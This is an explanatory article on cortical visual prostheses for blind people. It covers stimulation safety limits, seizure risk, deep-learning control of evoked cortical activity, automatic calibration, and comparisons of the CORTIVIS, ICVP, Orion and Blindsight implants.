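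Changing the current during a pulse train might reduce the charge further. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on artificial touch in which stimulation began with a brief, strong burst and then dropped to a lower level, as nerve signals from the skin do when a hand touches an object. In three people, this produced more natural sensations with less charge. Researchers have tested the approach mainly for touch, so it is unclear whether it would work for phosphenes.

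### Published safety limits

The best-known limit is the Shannon equation. According to *Safety of long-term electrical peripheral nerve stimulation*, Shannon derived it largely from experiments by McCreery and colleagues:

log *D* = *k* − log *Q*

*D* is the charge density, the charge per phase divided by the electrode's surface area. A higher *k* allows stronger stimulation, and the usual limits for *k* are between 1.5 and 2. The review gives both quantities in nanocoulombs, but these values of *k* make sense only with microcoulombs.

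The first volunteer's average threshold was 0.0112 microcoulombs per phase, at a density of 374 microcoulombs per square centimetre. Multiplying the two gives 4.2, so *k* is about 0.62, well below the limit. Even her highest thresholds give a *k* of about 1.14. Other published limits lead to different conclusions.

| Published limit | First volunteer's average threshold | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
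| Shannon equation, *k* of 1.5 | 0.62 | Yes |
| Charge density for microelectrodes, 100 to 200 microcoulombs per square centimetre | 374 | No |
| Charge per phase for very small microelectrodes, 4 nanocoulombs | 11.2 | No, but her electrodes were larger |

The density limit comes from *Modular Current Stimulation System for Pre-clinical Studies*, which gives a much lower limit, about 30, for the large electrodes used in clinics. Fernández and colleagues judged their stimulation safe. They argue that the true density was probably lower than 374 because the electrodes' rough iridium oxide coating makes their surface area much larger than the area of their outline.

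The 4-nanocoulomb limit applies to electrodes with a surface area under 2,000 square micrometres, while the volunteer's figures imply an area of about 3,000. *Amplitude- and frequency-dependent activation of layer II/III neurons by intracortical microstimulation* argues that this limit may be too strict to be useful, since restoring sensation or movement typically takes 3 to 10 nanocoulombs. But in the same paper's animal experiments, a few neurons stayed active after stimulation above 16 nanocoulombs had ended, a possible sign of harmful overstimulation. Some of the first volunteer's electrodes needed more than 16 nanocoulombs, though the animals' electrodes were about a quarter the size, which concentrated the charge.

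The Shannon equation may also be unreliable for needle electrodes. *Investigation of a New Electrode Array Technology for a Central Auditory Prosthesis* notes that most of the underlying studies used surface electrodes. The equation covers only a single pulse, although *Spatial Transcriptomics as a Novel Approach to Redefine Electrical Stimulation Safety* cites evidence that pulse rate and the share of time spent stimulating also affect safety. The original researchers looked for visible damage, such as shrunken neurons, in stained tissue. Cells under stress can look normal, so stimulation that causes no visible damage might still do harm.

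Long-term experience in people is more reassuring. UPMC reported in July 2026 that five volunteers with spinal cord injuries had received 168 million pulses over a combined 27 years of implant time, without a serious adverse event. The arrays were in the part of the cortex that processes touch. Hu and colleagues list studies of touch in people that used currents of up to 100 microamps and phases of about 200 microseconds, or up to 20 nanocoulombs per phase, close to the top of the first Elche volunteer's range. They caution against treating such settings as universally safe, because the risk also depends on the electrode, the tissue and the length of the experiment.

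Because the limits differ so much, using less current is useful even for a device that already meets one of them. It provides a margin against harm that the equation may not predict.

### Seizures and total current

Limits for a single electrode do not account for many electrodes being active together. Strong stimulation can excite enough neurons at once to set off a seizure, and repeated stimulation can cause kindling, in which the brain gradually becomes more prone to seizures.

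Surface electrodes are more concerning because they need more current. Beauchamp and colleagues estimate that a penetrating electrode needs less than a tenth as much current as a surface electrode, while Fernández and colleagues estimate a hundredth to a thousandth as much. Surface electrodes need several milliamps and the Elche needles needed 66.8 microamps on average, so the ratio is somewhere in the tens. The estimate from Fernández and colleagues fits only the most sensitive needles.

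Seizures were among the problems with Dobelle's surface implants, according to *Advances in implantable bionic devices for blindness*. Second Sight's more recent Orion implant has 60 surface electrodes. Healio (2019) reported that one of the first six Orion users had a seizure within a year. The six-year results in Neurotech Reports' *Vendors Report Progress with Cortical Visual Prosthetics* include no further seizures after the researchers adjusted the stimulation. This is consistent with a risk that depends on the stimulation settings, but it is hard to tell from a single seizure whether the adjustment prevented others.

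The first Elche volunteer received thousands of pulse trains without a seizure or any sign of kindling. However, the trial excludes people with a history of seizures, and her equipment could stimulate only 16 electrodes at once, which would carry about 1.1 milliamps in total at her mean single-electrode threshold. Beauchamp and colleagues consider one milliamp through a single surface electrode of little concern, but warn that driving dozens at that level could injure tissue and cause unwanted changes in brain activity. A hundred penetrating electrodes at 48 microamps each would carry 4.8 milliamps in total, which is in the range that surface electrodes use. They would spread that current over more tissue than one surface electrode does, so the risk may differ, but penetrating electrodes lose part of their advantage as their number grows.

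Fernández and colleagues suggest interleaving the pulses, or sending them to different electrodes in turn. At 300 pulses a second, each electrode starts a new pulse every 3.3 milliseconds. Each pulse lasts 0.4 milliseconds, so up to eight groups of electrodes could take turns without overlapping. Using eight groups would cut the peak current to about an eighth, but the total charge would stay the same. Neurons can add up inputs that arrive a few milliseconds apart, so interleaving may reduce the risk of a seizure by less than it reduces the peak current.

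### Electrode wear, heat and power

Too much charge can damage the electrode as well as the tissue. The charge builds up a voltage at the metal surface until irreversible chemical reactions begin, usually starting with the splitting of water. *Electrochemical and electrophysiological considerations for clinical high channel count neural interfaces* explains that the safe current depends mainly on the electrode's material and falls as pulses get longer.

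It is less clear whether less current would make an implant last longer. In the touch study, an average of 64 per cent of electrodes still worked, and they declined faster in the later years. But the study's preprint, *Intracortical microstimulation in humans*, reports no direct harm to the electrodes from stimulation, so age and the body's reaction to the implant may have mattered more.

Needing less current could still help as an implant ages, because it would leave more room for thresholds to rise. An electrode stops being useful once its threshold passes the highest current the device can safely deliver. Thresholds rose by about 3.5 microamps a year in the touch study, and by 15.6 microamps in four months in the first Elche volunteer.

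The Elche accounts do not report how much the array warmed the brain, but a rough calculation shows how heat depends on current. The heat released in a simple resistance is:

*P* = *I*²*R*

In this equation, *P* is power and *R* is resistance. Fernández and colleagues measured an average impedance of 47,000 ohms. If all of this were resistance, a current of 66.8 microamps would release about 0.2 milliwatts while it flows, or 0.02 milliwatts averaged over a pulse train. A thousand electrodes stimulating continuously would release about 20 milliwatts. Because the current is squared, cutting it by 20 per cent would reduce this heat by 36 per cent.

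The saving in battery power would be smaller. A stimulator with a fixed supply voltage uses power in proportion to the current, so the same cut would save at most 20 per cent of the power for stimulation. The amplifiers, wireless link and processor would still need power. A device like the one in the *Neuron* study would also have to record before each stimulation and run a neural network, which could use some of the power saved.

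### From 96 channels to thousands

Beauchamp and colleagues describe a monkey with 16 Utah arrays in its visual cortex, enough for about a thousand phosphenes. If a human device grew from 96 electrodes to 1,000 and kept the same share of them active, it would have to cut the current per electrode by about 90 per cent to keep the total current unchanged. A model that saved less than that would still make the increase easier to manage.

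The percentage of current saved might also change with the number of electrodes. More electrodes give an optimizer more ways to produce a target response, including some that need less current. But a prosthesis has to make light appear in particular places, so if an insensitive electrode is the only one that produces a phosphene at the right point, the model cannot replace it with a sensitive electrode whose phosphene appears elsewhere. The more of the visual field an image fills, the fewer such substitutions are possible.

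Learning the interactions would also take more data, because a thousand electrodes form nearly half a million pairs, over a hundred times as many as 96 electrodes do. Training a separate model for each array would avoid most of this work if distant arrays had little effect on one another. In the rat experiments, activity spread over a few millimetres, so neighbouring arrays might still interact near their edges.

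Hardware may limit the number of electrodes before current does. Fernández and colleagues expect that surgeons could implant seven to ten wireless arrays in the time one wired array takes, but warn that it may be hard to send data to so many electrodes and stimulate through them. Van der Grinten and colleagues propose building energy and safety limits into the training of the program that chooses the stimulation. For a large implant, those limits would have to cover the total current as well as the current through each electrode, because a pattern can be safe at every electrode and still excite too much of the cortex at once.

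## From recorded activity to what the man saw

UC Santa Barbara reports that the activity recorded after stimulation was a better predictor than the stimulation settings of what the 27-year-old saw, including the shape, size, brightness and colour of his phosphenes. The abstract of *Deep learning-based control of electrically evoked activity in human visual cortex* describes the predictions as "substantially better", but gives no figure and no separate results for each feature.

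A separate score for each feature would help, because some features are much easier to predict than others. The first CORTIVIS volunteer usually saw white phosphenes, with an occasional yellowish or sepia one when the current was weak. If the man's phosphenes were as uniform as hers, a program that always predicted "white" would nearly always be right, so a high score for colour would mean very little.

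### Comparing two predictors

The usual way to make such a comparison is to train two programs on the same trials. One receives the stimulation settings *s* and the other receives the recorded response *r*. Each learns to predict the report *y*:

*ŷ* = *h*₁(*s*)  or  *ŷ* = *h*₂(*r*)

The researchers then score both programs on trials they kept out of training.

The first volunteer's run of ten identical pulse trains shows the weakness of relying on settings alone. Because the settings never changed, *h*₁ would have to make the same prediction all ten times, and its best prediction, "no phosphene", would be right only six times. A program that used the recordings could change its prediction from trial to trial. But Fernández and colleagues found that the trains increased firing even when she saw nothing, so checking only whether firing had risen would have worked no better. The program would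 have needed a finer measure, such as the size of the increase or its pattern across electrodes. Across all her recorded trials in which activity rose, she reported a phosphene on 74.7 per cent.

There is a theoretical reason to expect recordings to do better than settings. Current can affect what a person sees only through its effect on neurons. If *R* stands for the complete activity of the brain after stimulation, a standard result in information theory, the data processing inequality, gives:

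*I*(*s*; *y*) ≤ *I*(*R*; *y*)

Here *I* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A complete recording would therefore be at least as informative about the percept as the settings are. But a Utah array picks up only the activity near its needles, mixed with noise and stimulation artefacts, so its recordings could easily have been less informative. The *Neuron* result suggests that even this small sample contains a good deal of information about what the man saw.

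The size of the advantage also depends on how well *h*₁ used the settings. Fine and Boynton's virtual patient predicted volunteers' reports fairly well without recordings. In the first CORTIVIS volunteer, brightness increased with current up to about 90 microamps. Phosphenes looked larger when the researchers stimulated more electrodes, and more elongated when the two electrodes they stimulated were further apart. A simple program given a list of currents might miss some of these patterns, which would make the recordings look better by comparison.

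A fair comparison should also include resting activity. *Prestimulation neuronal activity predicts visual awareness of phosphene* (2024), a letter in the journal *Brain Stimulation*, reports that activity before a pulse can predict whether a person will see anything. The *Neuron* abstract compares the recorded response with "stimulation parameters alone", which excludes this activity. A program given both the settings and the resting activity might close some of the gap. That would help a prosthesis, which has to choose a pattern before it can record the response.

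### The study of two blind volunteers

The Elche group has also used a simpler method to link recorded activity to what people saw. In *Neural correlates of phosphene perception in blind individuals*, published in *Science Advances* in November 2025, Grani, Fernández and colleagues studied two blind volunteers, each with an array of 100 electrodes in the visual cortex. According to the abstract, reprinted by Neuroscience News, the team recorded the activity around the electrodes while stimulating.

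John Pezaris, who studies visual prostheses at Massachusetts General Hospital, said in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain that the researchers stimulated one electrode, or a small cluster of neighbouring ones, and recorded from the electrodes around it. In the first volunteer's run of ten trains, however, the recording came from the stimulated electrode itself, where the artefact is strongest.

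In both volunteers, activity near the stimulated site was consistently higher on trials when they reported a phosphene. The team studied brightness in only one of them. That volunteer saw brighter phosphenes when the pulses came faster or the train lasted longer, and the brightness ratings rose with the amount of recorded activity.

The team also sent two pulse trains in succession to find out when the volunteers would see two phosphenes instead of one. Both volunteers needed an interval of about 300 milliseconds, and the amount of activity was related to whether they reported one phosphene or two. The interval is close to the 250 milliseconds that the first CORTIVIS volunteer needed. At that interval, she usually saw two phosphenes even from neighbouring electrodes, and always did from electrodes at least 0.565 millimetres apart.

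Xing Chen of the University of Pittsburgh compares this interval to the refresh rate of a monitor. The comparison is probably too pessimistic. Taken literally, it means that 300 milliseconds would allow only about three updates a second, which would make it hard to follow a moving person. An artificial image might be able to change faster than a user can count flashes, just as a film looks smooth because viewers cannot see its frames separately. The volunteers who recognised traced letters were seeing phosphenes that followed one another quickly.

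The links with brightness and with separate flashes are harder to interpret than the link with detection. A longer train of pulses makes a phosphene brighter and also gives the neurons more to respond to. Brightness and activity would therefore rise together even if the recordings added no information beyond the stimulation settings. The interval between two trains could also affect both the activity and the number of flashes the man sees. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing trials with identical settings.

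Detection suits that approach because the same weak train sometimes produces a phosphene and sometimes does not. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a review of recordings from inside the human brain, describes the same method in research on consciousness. Researchers present a stimulus that people can only just perceive, then compare the trials in which people report it with the trials in which they do not. Chen's and Lozano's summaries of the *Science Advances* study do not make clear how far the team held the settings constant.

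According to the university's announcement, the volunteers recognised complex patterns, movements, shapes and some letters, and the system adapts to neural responses in real time. These claims go further than the paper's abstract, which covers thresholds, brightness, the interval between flashes and the prediction of percepts from activity, and presents the use of recordings to control percepts as a potential application. Pezaris points out that the study examined individual phosphenes and did not test shapes or scenes. The volunteers may have recognised letters in other sessions, but the study's findings do not explain how.

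The 27-year-old may have been one of the two volunteers. If so, the *Science Advances* and *Neuron* studies are not fully independent evidence that recordings can predict percepts.

### Calibration without asking the user

Science Media Centre Spain published comments from four researchers, three of whom declared ties to the Elche group. Lozano did a doctorate co-supervised by Fernández and now works in his laboratory. Chris Klink's laboratory at the Netherlands Institute for Neuroscience collaborates with Fernández's. Chen has published several papers with Fernández and is a co-founder and shareholder of the neurotechnology company Phosphoenix. All four praised the study, but only Pezaris declared no conflict of interest.

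They were most interested in the prospect of automatic calibration. Pezaris writes that the makers of any high-resolution implant need an objective way to tell what a given current makes a person see, and need to apply it to thousands of electrodes without exhausting the user. At the speed of the Elche team's manual procedure, finding the thresholds of a thousand electrodes would take between three and a half and just over five hours.

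An automatic procedure could start by sending a weak pulse train through one electrode and measuring the response at neighbouring electrodes. The device would increase the current until the activity reached the level that had accompanied a phosphene in earlier tests. It would store that current, move to the next electrode, and repeat the process whenever thresholds drifted.

Chen expects this to let people start using an implant sooner after surgery and to help keep the current at the lowest level that produces useful vision. Clinicians could also estimate the brightness of each phosphene from the recordings. Controlling brightness would give users information beyond each light's position, which might make objects easier to recognise. Chen mentions colour as another possibility, but the study does not report any control over it.

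Pezaris writes that the team "appear to have solved two important outstanding problems". This seems too strong. The study found a signal that an automatic procedure could use, but none of the four sources describes a test in which a program set the thresholds by itself and volunteers then confirmed them. The program would also need some initial reports from the user to learn how much activity accompanies a phosphene. If that amount varies widely between electrodes, the user might still have to answer many questions.

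Calibration, however, does not require an accurate prediction on every trial. A device could repeat the same train and average the responses, so even a fairly weak relationship between activity and perception might be enough to find a threshold. This would require more stimulation. If a thousand electrodes each needed ten trains, at one train a second, the procedure would take nearly three hours.

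Klink asks what calibration would be like for the user. It requires many repetitions, and a substantial share of them would produce phosphenes. The volunteers in the experiments seemed highly motivated, but someone using a prosthesis at home might have to sit through hours of flashes that represent nothing. Klink thinks developers need to consider how to fit calibration into the device's use and explain it to patients.

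The amount of activity near an electrode also does not reveal where its phosphene will appear. *Large scale mapping of artificial perceptions for neuroprostheses* presents NEUmap, a largely automated method for finding these positions from spontaneous activity across the visual cortex. Neurons that represent neighbouring parts of the visual field tend to be active together, so correlations between electrodes help predict which phosphenes should appear close together. Since the method uses spontaneous activity, it should spare the user many of the flashes that worry Klink. It could also help people who cannot hold their gaze steady, or whose spontaneous phosphenes make it hard to notice the evoked ones.

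Researchers do not yet know how well automatic calibration would work in other people. Pezaris found the two volunteers' results largely consistent, with some differences, and notes that the visual cortex responds differently from person to person. Lozano wants the team's results repeated in a larger group. Klink points out that animal experiments could test stimulation settings much more systematically, although animals cannot describe what they see.

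### How far researchers can rely on reports

Researchers can often check a report of ordinary sight against the object itself. When the 65-year-old volunteer insisted that his natural sight was returning, Alfaro and colleagues tested him by asking where a researcher's arms were. A phosphene has no external object to compare it with. The researchers can check whether his reports depend on the current and stay consistent, but they cannot see the light themselves.

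For strong stimulation, these checks can be convincing. Signal detection theory, which separates the ability to notice something from the willingness to say yes, combines the rates at which the first CORTIVIS volunteer reported phosphenes on real and sham trials:

*d*′ = *z*(0.947) − *z*(0.046) ≈ 3.3

The function *z* converts each proportion into a number of standard deviations. A *d*′ of zero would mean she could not tell real trials from sham ones, so 3.3 is very good. Fernández and colleagues also gave her pairs of stimuli and asked which had produced a phosphene. She was right more than 95 per cent of the time, and a general tendency to say yes could not have helped her in this test.

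Reports are less reliable near threshold, where the answer also depends on how sure a person wants to be before reporting a phosphene. When the team measured thresholds, they told the woman to count only clear phosphenes, but with currents below 5 microamps she often noticed a very dim light, which she called a "change of intensity". She could therefore have seen something faint in a trial recorded as "no phosphene". Another volunteer with a looser standard might have a lower measured threshold even if their cortex responded the same way. An automatic procedure trained on such answers would reproduce the volunteer's standard, so a developer would have to decide how visible a phosphene needs to be.

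Descriptions of appearance are harder to check. The woman's scale for brightness and size had no fixed unit, and her idea of a 3 out of 5 could have changed over six months. She could draw a shape on a tablet, but the result also depended on how well she drew. Errors like these would usually make reports harder to predict from either settings or recordings. But they could make recordings seem the better predictor if a change in the volunteer's state, such as tiredness, affected both the neural response and the answer.

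### Activity that predicts a percept may not cause it

Tiredness, for example, might be a common cause of weaker cortical responses and overlooked faint lights, because it can make a volunteer less attentive. The response would then help predict the volunteer's report even if it did not produce the percept.

The first CORTIVIS volunteer saw spontaneous phosphenes that did not coincide with any increase in the firing recorded by her array, so they may have started in parts of the brain that the array did not reach. A recording that shows no response is therefore weak evidence that a person saw nothing.

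For calibration, it may be enough that the recorded response reliably correlates with what the man sees. Control requires a causal link, because producing a chosen response is useful only if that response determines what he sees. Using the *Neuron* team's methods, researchers could test this by finding two very different stimulation patterns that produce the same recorded response. They could then ask the man whether he sees the same phosphene with both. They could also compare patterns with the same total current but different responses. If what he saw followed the response in both tests, the evidence for a causal link would be much stronger.

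The finding on consistency comes closest to such a test. The patterns that brought the man's cortical responses closer to their targets also gave him more consistent percepts, as expected if percepts depend on those responses. But the abstracts of *Deep learning-based control of electrically evoked activity in human visual cortex* and its preprint do not describe how the researchers measured consistency, and different measures could lead to different conclusions.

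In *Percepts evoked by multi electrode stimulation of human visual cortex* (2022), stimulating the same three electrodes together produced a consistent arrangement of phosphenes, but its position, size and orientation varied from trial to trial. These percepts were therefore consistent in shape but not in position. Someone might still recognise a letter that moved slightly, but would have trouble reaching for a cup whose apparent position shifted.

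Even a simple measure based on yes-or-no answers can mislead. If a person has a probability *p* of seeing a phosphene on each trial, and the trials are independent, the probability that two answers agree is:

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Two answers agree half the time when *p* is 0.5, and 82 per cent of the time when *p* is either 0.9 or 0.1. The network's patterns could therefore have produced more consistent answers by making phosphenes more likely to appear, without giving the researchers control over their shape or colour. Users would still benefit from seeing phosphenes more reliably. The patterns also needed less current, so the greater consistency did not come just from stronger stimulation.

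Practice could also contribute. The first CORTIVIS volunteer learned to tell a pattern that looked like a horizontal line from one that looked vertical. She was right 81.4 per cent of the time over 22 sessions, and reached 100 per cent in later ones. If the *Neuron* researchers had tested the conventional patterns first and the network's patterns later, the man might have become more consistent through experience alone. Mixing the two kinds in random order would prevent this.

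### From a predicted percept to a chosen one

A program can predict a percept from a response that has already happened, but researchers who want to produce a chosen percept need to know in advance which response would go with it. The man's reports could help them find responses that went with small round phosphenes, for example. But he could not supply an example of a letter he had never seen through the implant, so they would have to work out the response for that letter from simpler percepts. His cortex might also be unable to produce that response.

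There is also a problem of timing. The recording that best predicts a phosphene becomes available only after the current has flowed. Before then, a device would have to use the forward model's predicted response:

*ŷ* = *h*₂(*f*(*s*, *b*))

The forward model *f* receives only the stimulation pattern *s* and the resting activity *b*, so its prediction, unlike a recording, cannot include anything unexpected that happens during stimulation. Some of the advantage that recordings have over settings will therefore disappear when a device has to choose a pattern in advance. A better measure of progress towards control would be how well predicted responses forecast the man's reports, but the *Neuron* abstract gives this result only for recorded responses.

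To test the network directly, the researchers could choose a percept, such as a short vertical line, find a pattern that should produce it, and ask the man to pick what he saw from several options, without telling him which one they intended. Beauchamp and colleagues did something similar when they traced letters with surface electrodes and asked volunteers to name them. The published results from Elche do not include such a test of the network.

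Recordings made after stimulation could still help a prosthesis correct its mistakes. If the response suggested that a phosphene had failed to appear, the device could stimulate again. It would sometimes repeat a phosphene that the user had already seen, but if the second train followed within the 300 milliseconds or so that the two volunteers needed to tell flashes apart, the user might see only one flash.

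## What a usable prosthesis would still need

In the *Neuron* experiments, the researchers gave the network a target response and checked whether the man's cortex produced it. To help someone cross a street, a prosthesis would have to work out the targets itself from a camera image, and the resulting phosphenes would have to give the person useful information.

Eduardo Fernández outlines the intended system in a university statement carried by Neuroscience News. A small camera in ordinary-looking glasses takes the place of the retina, a processor converts its images into stimulation patterns, and the implant delivers them to the visual cortex. To convert an image, the processor has to pick out what matters in the scene, choose phosphenes to represent it, work out which cortical response goes with those phosphenes, and find the currents that produce that response. The study tested only this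 last step.

### From a scene to a target response

Cortical implants can work without a target response. *Brain-Machine Interfaces to Assist the Blind* describes the Intracortical Visual Prosthesis (ICVP), a wireless implant from the Illinois Institute of Technology whose processor converts the camera image directly into a pattern that maps onto the electrodes. This approach requires designers to know where each electrode's phosphene appears, and it cannot account for how electrodes change one another's effects. The *Neuron* method could account for these interactions, provided someone can specify the correct target response.

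With a sighted person, researchers could show a picture, record the response in V1 and use that as the target, but a blind person's cortex does not respond to the picture. A network that predicts V1 activity from images might provide a target instead, though there is still little evidence that such networks resemble a blind person's V1.

Researchers could also build a library of recorded responses, each labelled with what the person saw. The library would need many more entries than the person has phosphenes, or a model to fill the gaps, because ten phosphenes can appear in 1,023 combinations and the response for a combination is not simply the sum of the responses for each phosphene.

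It may be easier to simplify the scene before choosing a target. The ICVP team has tried this by replacing the ordinary camera with a thermal one, which shows people as warm shapes against a cooler background. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology* that, in proof-of-concept tests with visible-light and thermal cameras, the implant helped a participant judge walking direction and tell occupied chairs from empty ones. Showing an occupied chair takes only a few phosphenes, far fewer than a face would. Developers of an Australian retinal implant have used face and object detection software for a similar purpose. The drawback is that the software has to predict what the user wants to know, and the user can't see anything it leaves out.

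### Covering the visual field

The first CORTIVIS volunteer's phosphenes all appeared near the centre of the left half of her visual field. With enough detail, phosphenes in that area might let a person read a large letter, but they would not reveal a bicycle approaching from the side.

Wider coverage requires electrodes on both sides of the brain and inside the calcarine sulcus, the deep fold that contains most of V1. The first ICVP recipient has 25 small arrays, all in the right occipital cortex. *Advances in artificial vision systems* describes the usual trade-off between surface electrodes, which cover a broad area with simpler surgery, and penetrating electrodes, which stimulate smaller areas of tissue. More penetrating arrays would widen coverage, but they would also increase the total current and the number of interactions a model has to learn.

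Even with good coverage, a prosthesis would confuse its user if the camera and the eyes pointed in different directions. According to *Contemporary approaches to visual prostheses*, users of existing cortical designs steer the camera with their head, and the devices do not use eye movements. But phosphenes move with the eyes. Suppose the camera points straight at a cup and the implant produces a phosphene at the centre of the visual field. If the user's eyes are turned 20 degrees to the left, the light will seem to be 20 degrees to the left of the cup, and the user will miss when reaching for the cup.

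An eye tracker could correct this by selecting the part of the camera picture that matches the direction of gaze. The *Neuron* study did not need one to show that it could produce a target response, but a prosthesis would, because the right target response for a given scene changes every time the eyes move.

### Leaving the laboratory

A device for daily life would need a wireless link instead of a connector on the skull. In a closed-loop device, that link would have to carry recordings out as well as commands in. At 30,000 samples a second and 16 bits a sample, which are common settings for recording spikes, 96 channels produce about 46 megabits of data a second, and a thousand channels would produce about 480. The implant could send much less by counting spikes itself and transmitting only the totals, but it would then need more electronics inside the head.

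According to *Advances in neuroprostheses*, power and heat are serious barriers to putting high-performance processors in implants, and the lack of computing on the device restricts closed-loop operation. A processor worn on the body could run the forward model or the inverse network instead. The network has only about 1.2 million parameters, so moving the recordings quickly and reliably is probably harder than the calculation.

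Daily life could also produce brain activity that was absent from the forward model's training data. The model's resting recordings came from a volunteer in an experiment. Someone using a prosthesis might be walking, listening to traffic or talking to a friend, and any of these could change activity in the visual cortex before a pulse. The researchers would have to collect training data in such conditions, or at least check that the model trained in the laboratory still predicted accurately in them.

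Safety is harder to manage at home as well. Zhou and colleagues cite interviews with the families of 12 of 16 people who had received visual cortical implants. Three of the 12 had suffered generalised seizures, which the researchers attributed to stimulation. The ICVP team has shown that scalp electrodes can detect abnormal brain activity in real time during stimulation and may give early warning of a seizure. This is practical in a laboratory, but few people would want to wear the electrodes all day.

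People have also stopped using a visual prosthesis that worked. Surgeons implanted the Argus II, a retinal device with 60 electrodes, in roughly 400 people. In one long-term study, all ten participants had stopped using it, after an average of 3.34 years. They mainly blamed poor performance, the quality of the vision and the mental effort of interpreting it. More consistent percepts, like those reported in the *Neuron* abstract, might reduce that effort, but only a trial in people's homes could show whether people would keep using the new implant.

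### Lasting for years

A person would expect an implant that requires brain surgery to last many years. The CORTIVIS team removes its arrays after six months, and the network in the *Neuron* study was trained on about four months of recordings.

The longest follow-up of a current cortical device comes from Orion, the surface implant that six people received in 2018 and 2019. Neurotech Reports says that after six years, fewer than 4 per cent of the electrodes had stopped working. But surgeons removed three of the six devices after three years, so the later results come from at most three people.

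Penetrating electrodes may be less durable, judging by the losses in the study of implants for touch, though those arrays were in another part of the cortex and the study periods differed. The ICVP's first recipient has had penetrating electrodes in the visual cortex since 2022. Illinois Tech's *Third Successful Implantation of Wireless Visual Prosthesis Brain Implant* (2026) says the project has completed four years of clinical testing, but does not report how many electrodes still produce phosphenes.

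Animal tests cover much shorter periods of use. Monash University's Gennaris, a wireless implant with up to 473 penetrating electrodes, ran for a total of more than 2,700 hours in three sheep without apparent harm. That total was spread across seven arrays, an average of about 386 hours each. Someone who used a prosthesis for eight hours a day would pass that average in seven weeks.

The *Neuron* method needs electrodes that keep recording as well as stimulating. Zhou and colleagues report that in the first CORTIVIS volunteer, low-frequency signals stayed stable over time, but high-frequency power gradually fell and activity at different electrodes became less synchronised. They consider this pattern more consistent with changes in the cortex than with a failing device. Either way, the forward model would receive recordings unlike those it was trained on, even if every electrode still produced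 a phosphene.

The implant may also outlast the organisation that supports it. Second Sight, the maker of Argus II, discontinued the device in 2019 for financial reasons, which raised concerns about who would support its users and treat late complications. Orion now belongs to a successor company, Cortigent, which has proposed a larger trial with about 60 patients at roughly ten US sites. Neurotech Reports doubts that the $15 million Cortigent expects to raise through a merger would cover it. The ICVP is a permanent implant, but according to its recruitment notice, participants will be studied for only one to three years. If an implant depended on a personal neural network, someone would have to maintain the software for as long as the person used it.

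### Retraining as the brain changes

Adjusting to the resting activity will not correct for every slow change in how the cortex responds, so the network in the *Neuron* paper would occasionally need new training data.

The original training set contained 6,302 stimulations. Repeating them all would take seven hours at one every four seconds, the interval between trains in one experiment with the first CORTIVIS volunteer. Retraining should need far fewer, because the network would already be roughly right. A prosthesis could also learn while in use, since every stimulation yields a new example of a pattern and its response.

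If the device learned only from ordinary use, however, it would keep sending the patterns it predicted to be best, and so would never detect that an electrode it had stopped using had become more effective. It would have to try other patterns from time to time, and the user would see some of these as meaningless flashes.

The target responses can also go out of date. If the tissue around a needle shifts, the needle may record different neurons, and the same values at the 96 electrodes may then correspond to a different percept. The network could match the old target perfectly while the person sees the wrong thing. The researchers would have to ask the user what they saw to detect this, so recordings could reduce the need for the user's reports but probably not remove it.

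In practice, the device and its user will both have to adapt. Michael Beyeler told UC Santa Barbara that "the device should adapt to the person, not the other way around", but users also learn what their phosphenes mean. The first CORTIVIS volunteer needed practice to tell some patterns apart. If retraining changed the phosphenes that stood for a doorway, she would have to learn to recognize a doorway again. Retraining should therefore change the currents while keeping the percept the same.

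### Who might benefit

The best candidates are people who once saw, whose eyes or optic nerves no longer work, and whose visual cortex still responds to stimulation. The six Orion participants included people blinded by glaucoma, optic nerve disease and injury. Long-term blindness does not rule someone out, since volunteers blind for 16 and 22 years still saw phosphenes.

Zhou and colleagues cite a World Health Organization figure of 43.3 million blind people in 2020. This overstates the number of candidates because it includes many people with cataracts, which surgeons can usually treat, and others whose retinas might suit a simpler implant. Some people would also refuse brain surgery for the limited vision that current devices provide.

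People born blind are a harder case, because their visual cortex has taken on other functions. Stimulating it might produce no sensation of light, or a sensation the person could not place in space. The ICVP project accepts only people who lost their sight as adults and had normal or nearly normal vision for at least their first ten years. CORTIVIS has a similar rule, so neither trial can show what would happen in someone who had never seen.

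Elon Musk has said that Blindsight, the visual implant from his company Neuralink, will let people born blind see, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says Neuralink is ready to cure blindness*. The company has published no human evidence for this. Even if a forward model learned how the visual cortex of someone born blind responds to current, and an optimizer reproduced those responses accurately, the person might still see nothing.

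### Other cortical implants

The cortical devices differ in more than their number of electrodes, as the table shows.

| Device | Electrodes | Channels | Records from the cortex? | People implanted | Tasks achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORTIVIS | Penetrating (Utah array) | 96 | Yes | 5 | Recognising some letters, locating objects |
| ICVP | Penetrating, in wireless groups of 16 | 400, 512 and 544 | None listed | 3 | Judging walking direction, finding an empty chair |
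| Orion | On the brain's surface | 60 | None listed | 6 | Locating fist-sized targets, detecting movement |
| Blindsight | Penetrating | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | None by 4 December 2026 | None in people |
| Research implant in monkeys | Penetrating (Utah arrays) | 1,024 | Yes | None | Telling directions of movement apart |

The ICVP has more channels than any other device here that has been implanted in people. Illinois Tech announced the third implantation on 7 May 2026, and Rush University Medical Center in Chicago announced the same operation on 29 October. Laws (2026) reports in *Scientists test brain implant that could help people with total blindness see* that surgeons chose the exact position of each array for this recipient, whereas in the first two operations they decided on placement during surgery. The new approach may produce a more useful spread of phosphenes, but no results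 have appeared yet.

The team compares the vision to looking through the holes of a kitchen colander. It does not let people read, recognise faces or give up a cane or guide dog. Nine months after surgery, the first recipient had a grating acuity of 2.3 logMAR or better. This scale is the logarithm of the smallest detail a person can make out, in minutes of arc:

logMAR = log₁₀(*a*)

A score of 2.3 means *a* is about 200 arcminutes, or 3.3 degrees, so the recipient could make out stripes about as wide as two fingers held at arm's length. Philip Troyk, who leads the project, told Laws that the next step is to move the device from the laboratory into people's daily activities.

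Orion's users were better at finding targets and identifying movement with the system on than with it off. Nader Pouratian, who presented the six-year results, considers detecting a person moving nearby a significant gain for someone with no other sight. These results, from a device with only 60 electrodes, show that a few phosphenes can be useful when the task is simple enough.

The monkey experiments come closest to the channel count a detailed image might need. Researchers stimulated electrodes in sequence through 1,024 channels, and the animals identified the direction in which the phosphenes appeared to move with 70 to 80 per cent accuracy. Monkeys can report a direction by moving their eyes, but they cannot describe how the phosphenes look.

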